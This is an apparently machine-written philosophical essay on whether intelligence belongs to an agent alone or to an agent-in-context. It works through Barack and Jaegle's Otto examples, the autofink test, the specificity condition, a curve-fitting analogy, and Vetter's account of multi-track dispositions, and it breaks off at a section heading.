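# The context-sensitivity problem for definitions of intelligence

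## Why some definitions tie intelligence to a setting

Intelligence is, roughly, the ability to learn, reason, solve problems and reach goals. Psychologists measure it in people, biologists look for it in animals, and computer scientists try to build it into machines, but they have not settled on a definition. They disagree partly about what has intelligence. On the usual view, it belongs to an agent, which is anything that acts, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a program. The agent's intelligence stays the same from one setting to another, as a person's height does. On a rival view, intelligence belongs to an agent and a setting together, because the same agent can succeed in one setting and fail in another. On this view, a question about how intelligent an agent is must specify the setting and the task.

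The agent-alone view has long been common in psychological testing. David Wechsler, who designed some of the best-known IQ tests, defined intelligence in 1958 as a global capacity of the individual to act purposefully, think rationally and deal effectively with the environment. *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1997) reprinted a statement with 52 signatories that first appeared in the Wall Street Journal in 1994. The signatories placed people along a single bell curve, with about 3 per cent above an IQ of 130 and about the same share below 70. A single curve fits most naturally with the idea that each person has a certain amount of intelligence, whatever the setting.

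Wechsler's definition mentions the environment, as do many others, but this does not by itself tie intelligence to a setting. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence in 2007 as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", a definition that *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) sets beside Wechsler's. Here the ability belongs to the agent, which shows it in those environments. Much the same is true of Pei Wang's definition of intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment when it has too little knowledge and too few resources. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, reports that 56 per cent of the experts in one survey endorsed Wang's wording, the highest share among nine definitions.

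Other writers give the setting a larger role. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* includes Howard Gardner's definition of intelligence as a person's potential, which a cultural setting can activate, to solve problems or make things that the culture values. What counts as using that potential therefore depends on the culture. Chen also describes a group of researchers, including David Gamez, who hold that an agent's level of intelligence varies with its environment. For example, a history teacher may do well in a discussion of the past but poorly on a physics question.

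In *Adaptive Intelligence* (2021), the psychologist Robert Sternberg describes intelligence as an interaction between a person, a task and a situation, not a trait inside the person. He points out that ordinary IQ tests cover a narrow range of situations, in which people solve school-like problems in a room, under a time limit, with high stakes. People might score differently if the room were noisy or stifling, or if they were told that their future depended on the result. His main evidence is the Flynn effect, a rise in IQ of roughly 30 points over the twentieth century in at least 14 countries, which was too fast for genes to explain. Much of the gain was in reasoning with abstract shapes, which testers had once considered fair to every culture.

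The Flynn effect is good evidence that scores depend on the world people grow up in, but weaker evidence that intelligence is not in the person. People in many countries also grew taller over the twentieth century because of changes around them, and we still treat height as a property of the person. Sternberg's own example of London taxi drivers, whose brains changed as they learned the city's streets, also describes a change inside the person.

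Mathematicians and computer scientists have reached similar positions. Frosini (2008), in *Does intelligence imply contradiction?*, treats intelligence as a relation between an entity and an observer within an environment, and calls studying it apart from its context "a contradiction in terms". Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, argues that because what a program does depends on the hardware that runs it, claims about the intelligence of software by itself have no objective basis. He models cognition as part of the environment.

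All of these positions need an argument about the bearer of intelligence, the thing that has it, as distinct from whatever caused it or helps it along. David Barack, of the University of Pennsylvania, and Andrew Jaegle, of the AI company DeepMind, give an unusually explicit one in *Extended Intelligence* (2022). They argue that the bearer is always an agent-in-context, a system made up of an agent and parts of its setting, which can include physical surroundings, other agents, tools and language. Their claim is about what has intelligence, not about the word "intelligence" or good testing practice.

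If they are right, much ordinary talk about intelligence needs revising. They deny that there is one general capacity to perform tasks in any context, and they hold that the intelligences of different agents are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale makes one greater than, less than or equal to another. They conclude that artificial general intelligence in the strict sense is impossible. This conclusion concerns what "general" can mean and does not limit how many human tasks a machine might learn to do.

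To challenge the usual view, Barack and Jaegle compare Fred, a master maker of stone axes in the Palaeolithic, with George, who pushes buttons in an automated factory in the year 3000. George makes far better tools with far less effort, and would beat Fred on any modern test. Barack and Jaegle doubt that anyone can know whether Fred would be running the factory if he had been raised in George's world. Fred's success depended on having the right family, submitting to years of harsh apprenticeship and having fine control of his hands, and some of that might not help him, or might even hurt him, in George's world. The comparison is suggestive, but it does not show what the bearer of intelligence is, so they turn to dispositions to answer that question.

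### Intelligence as a disposition

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. A fragile glass tends to break when something strikes it, and it is fragile even if nothing ever does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) emphasizes how odd it is that two objects can differ in their dispositions because of what they would do, even if neither ever does it.

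Barack and Jaegle define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks. A student who is good at maths could solve problems she has never seen, and a talented tennis player could play matches that will never take place. A rock cannot play tennis at all, which is different from playing it extremely badly. Barack and Jaegle want a definition that covers the whole range of performance, from dismal to superb, among things that can perform a task.

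Intelligence could instead be defined as a mechanism, a set of parts whose activities and organisation produce some result. But then people with differently organised brains would have different intelligences for that reason alone, and so would a person and a neural network that did a task equally well. A defender could instead define intelligence as a sketch of the mechanism that leaves out the details. Barack and Jaegle answer that a sketch is not a mechanism and that intelligent systems may not share even a sketch, especially once parts of the setting count as parts of the system.

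Another alternative is to call intelligence a capacity. They accept the word if it means much the same as "disposition", but they worry that it often implies success. Someone who makes misshapen, barely edible pancakes may lack the capacity to make pancakes, if that means decent ones, yet he has some potential to make them. A definition that set a high standard for success would exclude the lowest levels of intelligence. None of this proves that intelligence is a disposition, and they do not claim that it does. Their main argument assumes it.

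### Otto and Wotto

In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) asked where the mind stops and the rest of the world begins. They described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down in a notebook what he would otherwise forget. Barack and Jaegle adapt Otto to the question of intelligence and tell three stories about finding one's way.

Otto without the notebook sets out from his hotel in Manhattan for the Metropolitan Museum of Art. He makes wrong turns and doubles back. He does little more than turn at random and avoid traffic and the East River. But the streets form a regular grid, and given enough time he gets there.

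Otto makes the same trip more efficiently and reliably when he can consult what he has written in his notebook than when he has to wander without it.

Wotto, who also has Alzheimer's disease, has lost his phone on a hike in the woods and wants to get back to his car. The woods have no grid and few cues he can use. A hiker with a better memory could learn to steer by a bent twig or the angle of the sun, but Wotto cannot, so he wanders without finding the car.

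Barack and Jaegle set the threshold for "navigating" so that Otto without his notebook meets it and Wotto does not. The exact threshold matters less than the comparisons. When Otto loses his notebook, he performs worse, although he and the city stay the same. Otto without the notebook and Wotto have the same illness and no aids, but only Otto, who is on a street grid, reaches his destination. So the layout of Manhattan helps Otto even when he has no notebook. Barack and Jaegle conclude that the system that navigates is Otto-in-Manhattan.

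### The autofink test

An opponent can accept all three stories and agree that people do better with help, but still ask why the help should be part of what is intelligent. Barack and Jaegle begin their answer with the link between dispositions and sentences about what would happen.

If a glass is fragile, it seems to follow that it would break if someone struck it. More generally, if a system S is disposed to give response R to stimulus C, then S would give R if it underwent C. Many philosophers once hoped to define dispositions by conditionals of this kind. In 1994 C. B. Martin described an imaginary counterexample, a device attached to a live wire that makes the wire dead whenever a conductor is about to touch it. The wire is live, so it is disposed to conduct electricity on contact, yet no current would flow if a conductor touched it. Barack and Jaegle call any such blocker a fink. Lewis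 (1997) explains in *Finkish Dispositions* that the definition can also fail in the opposite case, where a thing lacks a disposition but would gain it from the stimulus and so give the response.

Barack and Jaegle argue that a disposition need not be the same thing as a true conditional, but that wherever there is a disposition, some such conditional is true. To protect this claim from finks, they read the conditional as a claim about the thing as it actually is. Real kitchen glasses do not harden on impact. They imagine a material called superunbreakabilium, which is fragile until the moment something strikes it and then does not break, but this material is not glass. Similarly, adding Martin's device to a wire produces a larger system, and that system, rather than the wire, fails to conduct. This reply works less well for a wire that really has been fitted with such a device, because that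 wire, as it actually is, would not conduct.

Their own argument requires a narrower claim, that nothing can be an "autofink", a system that blocks its own disposition. Suppose a system has the disposition to respond to a stimulus, but part of that same system prevents the response. Having the disposition implies that the system would respond. Since it would not, it did not have the disposition. Handfield and Bird (2008), in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, argue similarly about people who supposedly have a disposition to follow a rule but keep making mistakes. If the interference comes from lasting features of the person, they argue, one cannot say that the person has a straightforward underlying disposition to follow the rule. Not everyone agrees. A man with a strong man's muscles may still seem strong to us, even if some other feature of his body prevents him from lifting anything.

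Barack and Jaegle derive a test from the impossibility of autofinks. If a candidate for the thing that has a disposition would not respond to the stimulus with nothing added to it, then either it lacks the disposition or someone has drawn its boundary in the wrong place. They apply the test to a battery, a copper wire and a bulb socket, which together will light a bulb that anyone screws in. None of the six combinations that leave out one or two of these parts will light a bulb. The battery can produce a current, but the current needs both the wire and the socket to reach the bulb. The disposition to light bulbs therefore belongs to the whole circuit.

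On their view, agents are like the battery. Otto navigates when he is in Manhattan, with or without the notebook, so the system that includes the city passes the test. Wotto does not navigate in the woods, so either he has no disposition to navigate or the system that has it is not Wotto alone. The same should hold for any agent and any task, because performing a task requires various features of the setting, and an agent without them would not perform when the stimulus came. No agent passes the test alone, so whatever is intelligent must be something larger than the agent.

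The trouble is that Barack and Jaegle use different stimuli for the two men. They ask what Otto would do if placed in Manhattan, and what Wotto would do if placed in the woods. In Manhattan, Wotto would presumably manage about as well as Otto without the notebook. So even while lost in the woods, Wotto is still someone who would find his way on a street grid. A defender of the agent-alone view can say that this is the disposition that matters, and that Wotto has it in the woods but lacks the conditions for showing it. Lewis would have had a further reason to say so, because he held that a thing's dispositions depend only on what it is like in itself, which means that walking from the city to the woods cannot remove one. He also took up Martin's point that dispositions can come in pairs, with two things jointly producing a response. Otto and his notebook fit this description quite well. He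 is disposed to find the museum when he has a guide, and the notebook is disposed to guide a reader like him, so there is no need to posit a larger system that does the navigating.

### The plant and the oxygen

Barack and Jaegle raise a version of this worry about their own view. A plant has the disposition to produce oxygen and needs carbon dioxide to do so, but nobody thinks carbon dioxide is part of the plant. A thing can depend on something outside itself to show a disposition and still be the only bearer of it. The same might be true of Otto and Manhattan.

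They call this problem profound and admit that the autofink test cannot solve it. Repeating the test picks out the smallest system able to do the job, but that system contains everything the job requires, including air as well as the notebook. So they add a second requirement, the specificity condition. For a given agent and type of task, a thing belongs to the agent-in-context if it is part of the smallest system that passes the autofink test and is not also present across types of task. Otto cannot navigate without oxygen, but he cannot play tennis or solve a maths problem without it either, so oxygen is an outside requirement and not part of the intelligent system. The street grid is part of the system because it helps him get around but does not help with algebra.

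One objection is that Otto is present in all of his own tasks, so he should be excluded along with the oxygen. Barack and Jaegle reply that the question was which parts of the surroundings to count along with a given agent, so the agent is already taken as given. They define an agent minimally, as a policy (a rule that maps states and rewards to actions) together with the apparatus that implements it.

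The condition excludes oxygen, but it may also exclude some things that Barack and Jaegle want to keep. They list language among the parts of a human context, and people use language for a very large share of what they do. Otto's notebook raises the same problem if he also keeps recipes, appointments and tennis scores in it, because it then helps him with many types of task, as oxygen does. The result depends heavily on how finely one divides tasks into types, and Barack and Jaegle say that the literature on cognition has no settled way of counting them.

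They introduce the specificity condition as something that might, together with the autofink test, be enough to identify the system that has a disposition. By the end of the discussion, they no longer claim that the two conditions together are either necessary or sufficient. They claim only to have captured a range of central cases, such as Otto's, and expect other cases to cause trouble and perhaps require further conditions. They accept that the boundary of an agent-in-context may be vague, but insist that it includes Otto's street grid. They also allow that in some conversations the right subject of "is intelligent" may be the agent rather than the agent-in-context, and they don't mind if someone prefers to say that an agent simply is what they call an agent-in-context.

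Barack and Jaegle also distinguish an agent's circumstances from its context. A circumstance is any fact about the agent's situation, whether or not it matters to what someone is measuring. Otto's circumstances include the notebook in his pocket, the street grid, the colour of his coat and the name of the mayor. His context consists of the circumstances we hold fixed when we say how intelligent he is, so changing one of them changes what we are ascribing to him. Barack and Jaegle say that not every change in circumstances is a change in context. On their account, a different system is looking for the museum if Otto loses his notebook, though presumably not if he changes his coat. They treat this as a separate matter from the one about oxygen. The specificity condition is for deciding which things around an agent belong to the agent-in-context, and it leaves open which changes in those things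 make a new context. The notebook may well belong, but Otto keeps adding to it, and the condition doesn't determine whether a new line on a page makes a new context.

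## The objection from Otto's morning and evening, and the reply from curve fitting

Barack and Jaegle raise an objection to their own account. If intelligence belongs to an agent-in-context, then perhaps any change in the agent's surroundings, however small, produces a new bearer of intelligence. Otto with his notebook in the morning would be one bearer, and Otto with his notebook in the evening, after he has added a line to it, would be another. They add that nobody could then compare the two intelligences.

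Intelligence would become a maximally specific property, meaning that any difference in circumstance would make it a different property. That would make it nearly useless, because we call people intelligent partly to predict how they will do on other occasions. We couldn't use a test on Monday to predict how someone will do on Tuesday if Tuesday's intelligence were a different property.

The objection arises because Barack and Jaegle want to keep the ordinary judgment that Otto is more intelligent with the notebook than without it, at least as a navigator. Supporting that judgment requires a performance measure, which is a rule that turns what an agent does on a task into a score, such as how often Otto reaches the museum in a month. But Barack and Jaegle worry that the measure is itself part of the context in which someone assesses Otto. If so, a researcher who switched from counting arrivals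 to timing them would also create a new bearer, and using performance measures would add to the bearers that nobody can compare.

This part of the objection is easier to answer than the part about morning and evening. Otto, the notebook and the city don't change when a researcher decides to record minutes instead of arrivals. The researcher is measuring something different about the same system. (If Otto knew about the stopwatch and began to hurry, the measure would affect him, but that is a special case.) Even if the measure is part of the context, scoring two sets of trips by the same rule adds no difference between their contexts.

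Barack and Jaegle posted their paper in September 2022, and it does not seem to have drawn a published reply on this point. Others have raised similar worries about similar views. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, describe "intelligence pluralism", the view that intelligence consists of diverse capacities tied to particular contexts. On that view, any comparison of two systems would have to account for the exact pairing of agent and environment. But they point out that comparing a system with that exact pair means comparing it with itself.

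Oldenburg and colleagues also think that under pluralism, "intelligence" would no longer distinguish some species from others, because every surviving species would count as intelligent in its own niche. This is a different and perhaps smaller problem, since a term can apply to everything and still allow for degrees, as "has mass" does.

*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) raises a milder version of the worry. It suggests that comparing systems in different contexts might be harder on Attard-Frost's account, which treats intelligence as something people perform in relation to others and to social settings. This is a much weaker claim than that comparison is impossible, and the example of Otto's morning and evening, as it stands, does not establish even the weaker claim.

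### Three claims in one objection

Barack and Jaegle state the objection as an inference from a new bearer to the impossibility of comparison, and from there to a maximally specific property. This fails to separate three claims: that every change in circumstance makes a new bearer, that every new bearer has its own property, and that nobody can compare these properties. The second and third claims each need an extra premise to follow from the one before.

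Ordinary things survive a great deal of change. A car is the same car in the evening as it was in the morning, even if it is now wet and has less fuel, and an orchestra survives when a violinist retires. So the fact that Otto's system includes Manhattan does not show that it lasts only for a moment. Every change would produce a new bearer of intelligence only if every circumstance were essential to the system that has the intelligence. Barack and Jaegle have argued for the much weaker claim that some of the surroundings belong to the system.

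Even if morning Otto and evening Otto are two bearers, it does not follow that they have two different properties. Two sisters who are each 170 centimetres tall have the same height, and two glasses can be fragile in exactly the same way. The objection works only if a property changes whenever its bearer does.

A better argument for many properties starts from the nature of dispositions. We usually identify a disposition by a stimulus and a response, such as breaking when struck. If we build every circumstance into the stimulus, the disposition to reach the museum after setting out at four minutes past nine on a dry Tuesday with a full stomach is different from the disposition to reach it after setting out at four minutes past six. But we don't have to describe dispositions so finely. We call a glass fragile without giving it one disposition to break on Tuesdays and another to break on Wednesdays.

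Different properties can be comparable. Being 170 centimetres tall and being 180 centimetres tall are different properties, but a person with the first is shorter than a person with the second. Two quantities can't be compared when they have no common scale, as with a sofa's width and its age. So the objection also needs the premise that a small change in circumstance removes the common scale. In Otto's case the change plainly doesn't remove it, because he has the same task in the morning and in the evening, and we can count his arrivals in both cases.

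Oldenburg and colleagues rely on a similar premise when they use the word "exact". One of their examples is the desert ant, which finds its way home over featureless ground by keeping track of the distance and direction it has travelled. The same method would fail badly in a forest full of obstacles. Pluralists infer that different animals in different environments are solving different problems. That may be a good reason not to rank an ant against a forest animal that steers by landmarks. But two ants crossing the same desert also have slightly different surroundings, and the example gives no reason to think a biologist can't compare how reliably they get home.

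### The line and its parameters

Barack and Jaegle instead reply that not every change in an agent's circumstances is a change in context, and they explain this with an analogy from statistics.

The equation y = mx + b describes a straight line. The number m is the line's slope, and b is the height at which it crosses the vertical axis. Let m be 2 and b be 1. Then y is 3 when x is 1, and y is 9 when x is 4. Both x and y have changed, but we are still on the same line. If we change m to 3, we get a different line, on which y is 4 when x is 1. In this equation x and y are variables, while m and b are parameters.

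To fit a line y = mx + b to data, a statistician chooses values for m and b, holds them fixed, works out y for a range of values of x, and checks how close the results come to the data. She then tries other values of m and b, and prefers whichever line fits better overall.

Barack and Jaegle think that agents-in-context have both variables and parameters. A variable can change while the context stays the same, but a change in a parameter counts as a change of context. If the time of day is a variable, then Otto in the morning and Otto in the evening are one agent-in-context, just as two points can lie on one line.

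To illustrate the difference, suppose Otto sets out for the museum forty times, and we count how often he arrives within two hours.

| Invented results | Mornings | Evenings | All trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the notebook | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Without the notebook | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 20 (35%) |

If the notebook is a parameter and the time of day is a variable, then Otto with the notebook and Otto without it are two agents-in-context, which score 85 per cent and 35 per cent respectively.

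If the time of day is also a parameter, there are four agents-in-context, with scores of 90, 80, 40 and 30 per cent. We can still compare them, and the notebook adds 50 points in both the morning and the evening. But the extra division does not seem to gain us anything, because with the notebook Otto missed the museum once in the morning and twice in the evening, and three failures cannot split more evenly than that.

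Now suppose that every trip is a context of its own, because the traffic, the weather and Otto's breakfast were never the same twice. Then there are forty contexts with one outcome each, of which twenty-four score 100 per cent and sixteen score zero. We can still compare them, but only by whether Otto arrived. A disposition is a tendency, and we can't tell from one trip whether Otto had a strong tendency to arrive or a weak one and some luck. We can't repeat the trip to find out, because the repeat would be another context. We also can no longer say that the notebook helped, since that is a claim about many trips taken together.

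The same thing happens with lines. The point where x is 1 and y is 3 lies on the line with a slope of 2 that crosses the y-axis at 1, on the line with a slope of 1 that crosses it at 2, and on infinitely many others, so we cannot tell from one point which line it came from. Similarly, if every circumstance were a parameter, we would lose the ability to estimate anything. In practice, that is worse than losing the ability to compare, which is the loss the objection describes.

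The analogy also helps Barack and Jaegle in a way they do not mention. Two lines with different parameters can still be compared, since one can be steeper than the other or closer to the data. Statisticians fit a line mostly by comparing lines in this way. So comparison may still be possible even when the context really changes.

A variable can affect the outcome. On most lines, y changes whenever x does. In the same way, the time of day could be a variable even if Otto really does worse after dark. His one disposition would then include a tendency to do somewhat worse in the evening. So we cannot pick out the parameters simply by asking which circumstances affect his score.

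*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) finds a similar choice in deciding whether a system adapts to its surroundings. Suppose a program gives each input a fixed response. One person may call it adaptive because its output changes with the input, while another may call it a fixed rule because the same input always produces the same output. They agree about everything the program does, but disagree about whether a change of output under an unchanging rule counts as adaptation. Abel and colleagues think the answer depends on a prior choice about which changes matter.

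### A division that nobody has drawn

Barack and Jaegle believe there are grounds for dividing features into variables and parameters, but they do not say which features are which. They allow that most might be variables, or that all might be parameters, in which case even the smallest difference would make two contexts distinct. They conclude only that their view does not imply that intelligence is maximally specific.

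That conclusion is correct. Extended intelligence implies maximal specificity only if one adds that every feature is a parameter, which their account doesn't require. But their account doesn't rule this out either, so it doesn't settle the worry that intelligence would split into a different property for every trip.

Barack and Jaegle can't really stay so neutral, because their own account of testing depends on a division between features that are parameters of the context and features that aren't. They say that researchers who give several agents the same tasks and keep the context fixed can compare the results without any problem of incommensurability. But no two tests take place in identical circumstances. Two children who take the same exam in the same room have different chairs and had different amounts of sleep. If every feature were a parameter, nobody could keep a context fixed, and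 Barack and Jaegle would lose the kind of comparison they regard as safe.

Their method of finding the right system also leads to finer and finer contexts. Under the autofink test, if a system would not respond to the stimulus, either it lacks the disposition or we have drawn its boundary wrongly. In the invented numbers, Otto with his notebook failed to reach the museum on three trips. Read strictly, the test implies that on those trips either he had no disposition to navigate or we left something out of the system, such as dry weather. If we add dry weather, the next failure will make us add something else, and we could go on until every trip had its own context.

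The obvious way to stop this is to read the test as probabilistic, so that one failure does not show that the disposition was missing. Barack and Jaegle say that Otto succeeds "with greater probability" when he has the notebook, but they state the test in terms of what a system would do, with no allowance for bad luck.

In curve fitting, the person building a model draws the division by deciding what to treat as a parameter, and can draw it differently for another purpose. If the same is true of Otto, then whether he is one bearer all day or two depends on what a researcher wants to know. That would not be a problem for a claim about how to run tests, but Barack and Jaegle say their thesis is metaphysical and concerns which systems really are intelligent. They therefore need a division that does not depend on anyone's purposes.

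Abel and colleagues accept the relativity that Barack and Jaegle would have to resist. They describe agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and argue that any measurement of it must be relative to a "reference frame". A frame includes decisions about where the agent ends and its surroundings begin, and about what counts as pursuing a goal. They admit that it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. One candidate, which they draw from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is to choose the frame most useful for predicting or explaining what the system does.

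Statisticians use a related rule to decide how many parameters a model should have. Roughly, they add one when it improves predictions about new data enough to justify the complication. The notebook looks like a good candidate, and the time of day looks like a poor one. If Otto's 24 arrivals had fallen at random among his 40 trips, at least 17 of them would have landed on the notebook trips only about once in 650 tries.

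But this rule gives an odd answer if we use it to determine what Otto's contexts really are. Suppose he kept making two trips a day with the notebook, and after a thousand days had arrived on 900 mornings and 800 evenings. The rates would be the same as before, but the gap would now be far too large to attribute to chance, and a statistician would have good reason to model mornings and evenings separately. By this rule, Otto would have had one context after ten days and two after a thousand, although nothing about him or the city had changed. The rule is a good way to decide which distinctions are worth making with the available data, but a much less plausible way to discover how many bearers of intelligence there were.

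Barack and Jaegle's specificity condition might seem to provide a criterion already. It excludes from the agent-in-context anything that is also present across types of task, such as oxygen. Perhaps we could treat whatever it includes as a parameter and whatever it excludes as a variable. The notebook would then be a parameter, assuming Otto uses it only to find his way, and the time of day would be a variable, since he does everything at some time of day.

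Those are the right answers about Otto, but the proposal gives wrong answers in other cases. Oxygen would be a variable, so taking Otto to an altitude where he could barely walk would leave his context unchanged. The street grid would be a parameter, but work crews close and reopen streets every day, and Otto hardly seems to become part of a new system each time. So Barack and Jaegle are right to say, in a footnote, that what belongs to the system and what distinguishes one context from another are separate questions, but they don't answer the second.

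Using the condition for both jobs would also be circular, because we can apply it only after dividing tasks into types. Barack and Jaegle consider a formal rule that counts two tasks as distinct if the mathematical description of one can't be reduced to that of the other. They find it inadequate, partly because theorists can describe the same task in different ways and partly because many different tasks may have the same formal description. Telling those tasks apart, they say, requires details about the context. They also think that a change of context can change the task, as when a student takes a maths exam with a calculator and then without one. So to divide tasks into types, we would already need to know the contexts that we were using the condition to find.

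Clark and Chalmers suggested a different test for when an outside object counts as part of someone's thinking. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the object must be reliably available, easily accessible and automatically endorsed, meaning that its user relies on it without checking. We could adapt this test and say that Otto's context changes when his notebook starts or stops meeting these conditions. Leaving the notebook at the hotel would then change his context, but setting out in the evening instead of the morning, or having added a line since breakfast, would not.

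These results are sensible, but the test covers only things a person could trust or distrust, and Otto does not rely on the street grid in the way he relies on a written address. The test also leaves out tools people use with care. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* argues that people should not automatically accept what a language model tells them, so a model used well is something they consult and not an extension of their own thinking. Losing access to the model might still affect how well they work as much as losing the notebook affects how well Otto finds his way.

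### Fred, George and the comparisons that survive

When Barack and Jaegle introduce the idea that intelligence is incommensurable, they say that comparing across agents-in-contexts is "ill-posed". But they also say that one of two agents-in-context, Otto with his notebook and Otto without it, is more intelligent than the other relative to a measure. If both statements are true, "ill-posed" must mean something weaker than it seems to.

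Barack and Jaegle's main illustration is Fred the axe maker and George the button pusher. George has better tools and scores higher on modern tests, but he would do poorly on a test of the skills people needed in Fred's world, such as foraging, bargaining and shaping stone. Barack and Jaegle take this to show that neither man is more intelligent when considered apart from the world he lives in.

Some of these comparisons measure the men's workplaces as well as the men. The number of tools George produces is a score for George and the factory together, and the factory accounts for most of it. If Fred stayed at home, his workshop would produce no axes, whereas George's factory would go on turning out tool parts without him, only less efficiently. We could measure each man's contribution by comparing output when he is there with output when he isn't. As a proportion of the total, Fred's contribution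 would be much larger. This comparison is still relative to a measure, and either man's contribution might be different in another workplace. But it is about what the agent adds, which is closer to what most people want to know when they ask which of the two is more intelligent.

Barack and Jaegle allow that Fred's tolerance for failure and gift for selling might have served him well if he had grown up in George's world, but they doubt that anyone can know how he would have done.

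This is a good argument for being unsure, but a comparison can be well-posed even when we don't know its answer. To settle this one, we would need to know how well each man would make tools if he grew up in each world. That is four results, and the story gives only two. If Fred would have done better than George in both worlds, it would be strange to refuse to call him the better toolmaker. If each would have done better than the other in his own world, we could not rank them without saying which world we meant, and Barack and Jaegle would be right about this pair.

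The word "incommensurable" causes part of the difficulty. It usually implies that there is no common scale, but Barack and Jaegle say they use it to mean that any measure of intelligence is relative to an agent and a context. That does not rule out comparison. Speed is also relative. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, but we can still say which of two passengers is walking faster down the carriage.

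A better reason for doubting that there is a single ranking is that the order can depend on how the tests are weighted. Suppose agent A scores 100 per cent on one test and zero on a second, while agent B scores 50 per cent on both. If the tests count equally, A and B tie. If A's better test counts for 60 per cent of the total, A leads by 60 to 50, and if it counts for 40 per cent, B leads by 50 to 40. The scores alone don't determine which weights to use. Barack and Jaegle mention a similar contrast, taken from Crosby and Shevlin, between a Resilient Expert who does reasonably well in many conditions and a Fragile Genius who does brilliantly in very few. They doubt that anyone can find out which of the two is more intelligent by adding up performance over all contexts in a neutral way.

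They do allow that one agent-in-context can be better than another at a particular task, or across a set of tasks with stated weights. So "Otto does better with the notebook" still holds if we measure by counting arrivals. In the invented example, he does better with the notebook in both the mornings and the evenings, so the notebook comes out ahead however much weight we give to each. A different measure could reverse the result. If Otto stopped at every corner to read, the trips on which he did arrive might take longer with the notebook than without it, and someone who cared only about the speed of successful trips would say that he did better without it.

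On this reading, the thesis is more modest than its name suggests. Barack and Jaegle say that it is meaningless to claim that one person has more g than another, where g is the general factor that psychologists extract from people's scores on many mental tests. Their reason is that there is no disposition to perform tasks in general. But they accept that g measures a specific disposition to perform on intelligence tests in classroom-like settings. One person can surely have more of that disposition than another. So the comparison makes sense, and the objection is to what psychologists take it to show.

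Barack and Jaegle consider whether an artificial general intelligence that outdid the smartest human at every task people now perform would prove them wrong. They answer that such a machine would depend on technology, infrastructure and culture that did not exist when they wrote, so human beings would by then be part of a new context too. They say it is unfair to compare the machine with people without mentioning those contexts. This reply treats a change in technology as a parameter, which may be right, but they give no rule for deciding such cases. Besides, the machine and the people would be living in the same new world, where researchers could give them the same tasks under the same conditions. A comparison would therefore be possible, though Barack and Jaegle could still say that the results were about those tasks and not about tasks in general.

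*Street Smarts* (Curry 2021) defines intelligence in a way that is both relative to an interpreter and comparative. On this account, to be intelligent is to be comparatively good at solving intellectual problems that an interpreter thinks worth solving. Someone who cares about the problems of Fred's world and someone who cares about the problems of George's could then rank the two men differently without either of them making a mistake.

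For Otto, however, we have to choose which trips to count together as well as what to measure. Suppose it rained every time he went out without the notebook and never when he had it. Then 35 per cent might be his score without the notebook in any weather, or only in the rain, and deciding to count arrivals does not settle which.

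## The fragile glass and the pianist without a piano

Philosophers face a similar choice with things much simpler than Otto. A wine glass may break when it falls a metre onto stone but survive the same fall onto carpet, and the angle it lands at matters too. We can say that the glass has one fragility, which shows in some falls but not in others. Or we can say that it has a separate disposition for every combination of height, angle and surface, which would be like giving Otto a new intelligence for every trip. Yet people readily call one glass more fragile than another, so an account of what they mean might also help with Otto.

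### One disposition or infinitely many

A disposition is single-track if it can be captured by a single conditional sentence, such as "it would break if someone struck it". Vetter (2013), in *Multi-track dispositions*, sets two requirements for such a sentence. It must be true of everything that has the disposition, leaving aside finks and other interference, and it must cover every case in which something shows the disposition. If no single sentence meets both requirements, the disposition is multi-track.

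By this standard, fragility is multi-track. A fragile glass may break when dropped, when hit with a spoon, or when a soprano sings to it. An old wooden chair may split when moved to a room at a different temperature. If we define fragility by the sentence "it would break if someone hit it with a hammer", then a glass that breaks under the spoon hasn't shown its fragility, which is absurd. If we instead group all the triggers as "stress" and say "it would break under stress", the sentence is false of many fragile things, because a vase that a hammer would shatter may survive a change of temperature.

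Even the narrower disposition to break when struck needs more than one sentence, because blows vary in force. Vetter imagines three vases that all count as fragile in the same conversation. Meissen breaks under any blow of at least 1 newton (about the weight of a small apple), Ming needs at least 5 newtons, and Amphora needs slightly more than 5. The sentence "it would break under any blow of at least 5 newtons" is false of Amphora, which survives a blow of exactly 5, and it doesn't cover Meissen's breaking under a blow of 2. A higher threshold would leave out more breakages, and a lower one would make the sentence false of more vases. We would need a separate sentence for each exact force. The only single-track dispositions left are artificial ones, such as the disposition to break under a blow of exactly 8.35 newtons.

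Vetter reads Brian Ellis as holding that only the precise dispositions are real properties, and that "fragile" is an umbrella term for a group of them. Alexander Bird accepts that fragility is real but takes the precise dispositions to be more basic. Either view would suit someone who thinks Otto really has a different disposition for each trip and "Otto can find his way" is just a convenient summary.

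Vetter thinks physics supports the opposite view. Coulomb's law gives the force between two electric charges at any distance. If a particle's basic properties were separate dispositions, each to repel another particle at one exact distance, it would be a mystery why infinitely many of them fit a single formula. It is simpler to treat charge as one property and work out the particular forces from the law, much as we work out the points on a line from its slope and intercept. For fragility, Vetter proposes to drop the triggers from the definition and call a thing fragile if it can break easily. On this definition, the spoon and the soprano bring out the same property in two ways.

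Most metaphysicians accept that one disposition can have several tracks, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions E. J. Lowe as someone who denied it. It also warns against counting tracks too freely. "Poisonous" usually means poisonous to humans, but in another conversation it might mean poisonous to dogs or birds. The encyclopedia treats these as different dispositions that share a word, whereas striking, twisting and shaking are plausibly different triggers of one fragility.

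This is close to the distinction that Barack and Jaegle need. The species eating the substance is a parameter of "poisonous", because changing it changes which disposition we are talking about, whereas the kind of blow is a variable for "fragile". We can tell parameter from variable here because we already know fairly well what people use the two words for, but there is no such agreement about "intelligent".

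### Red, scarlet and crimson

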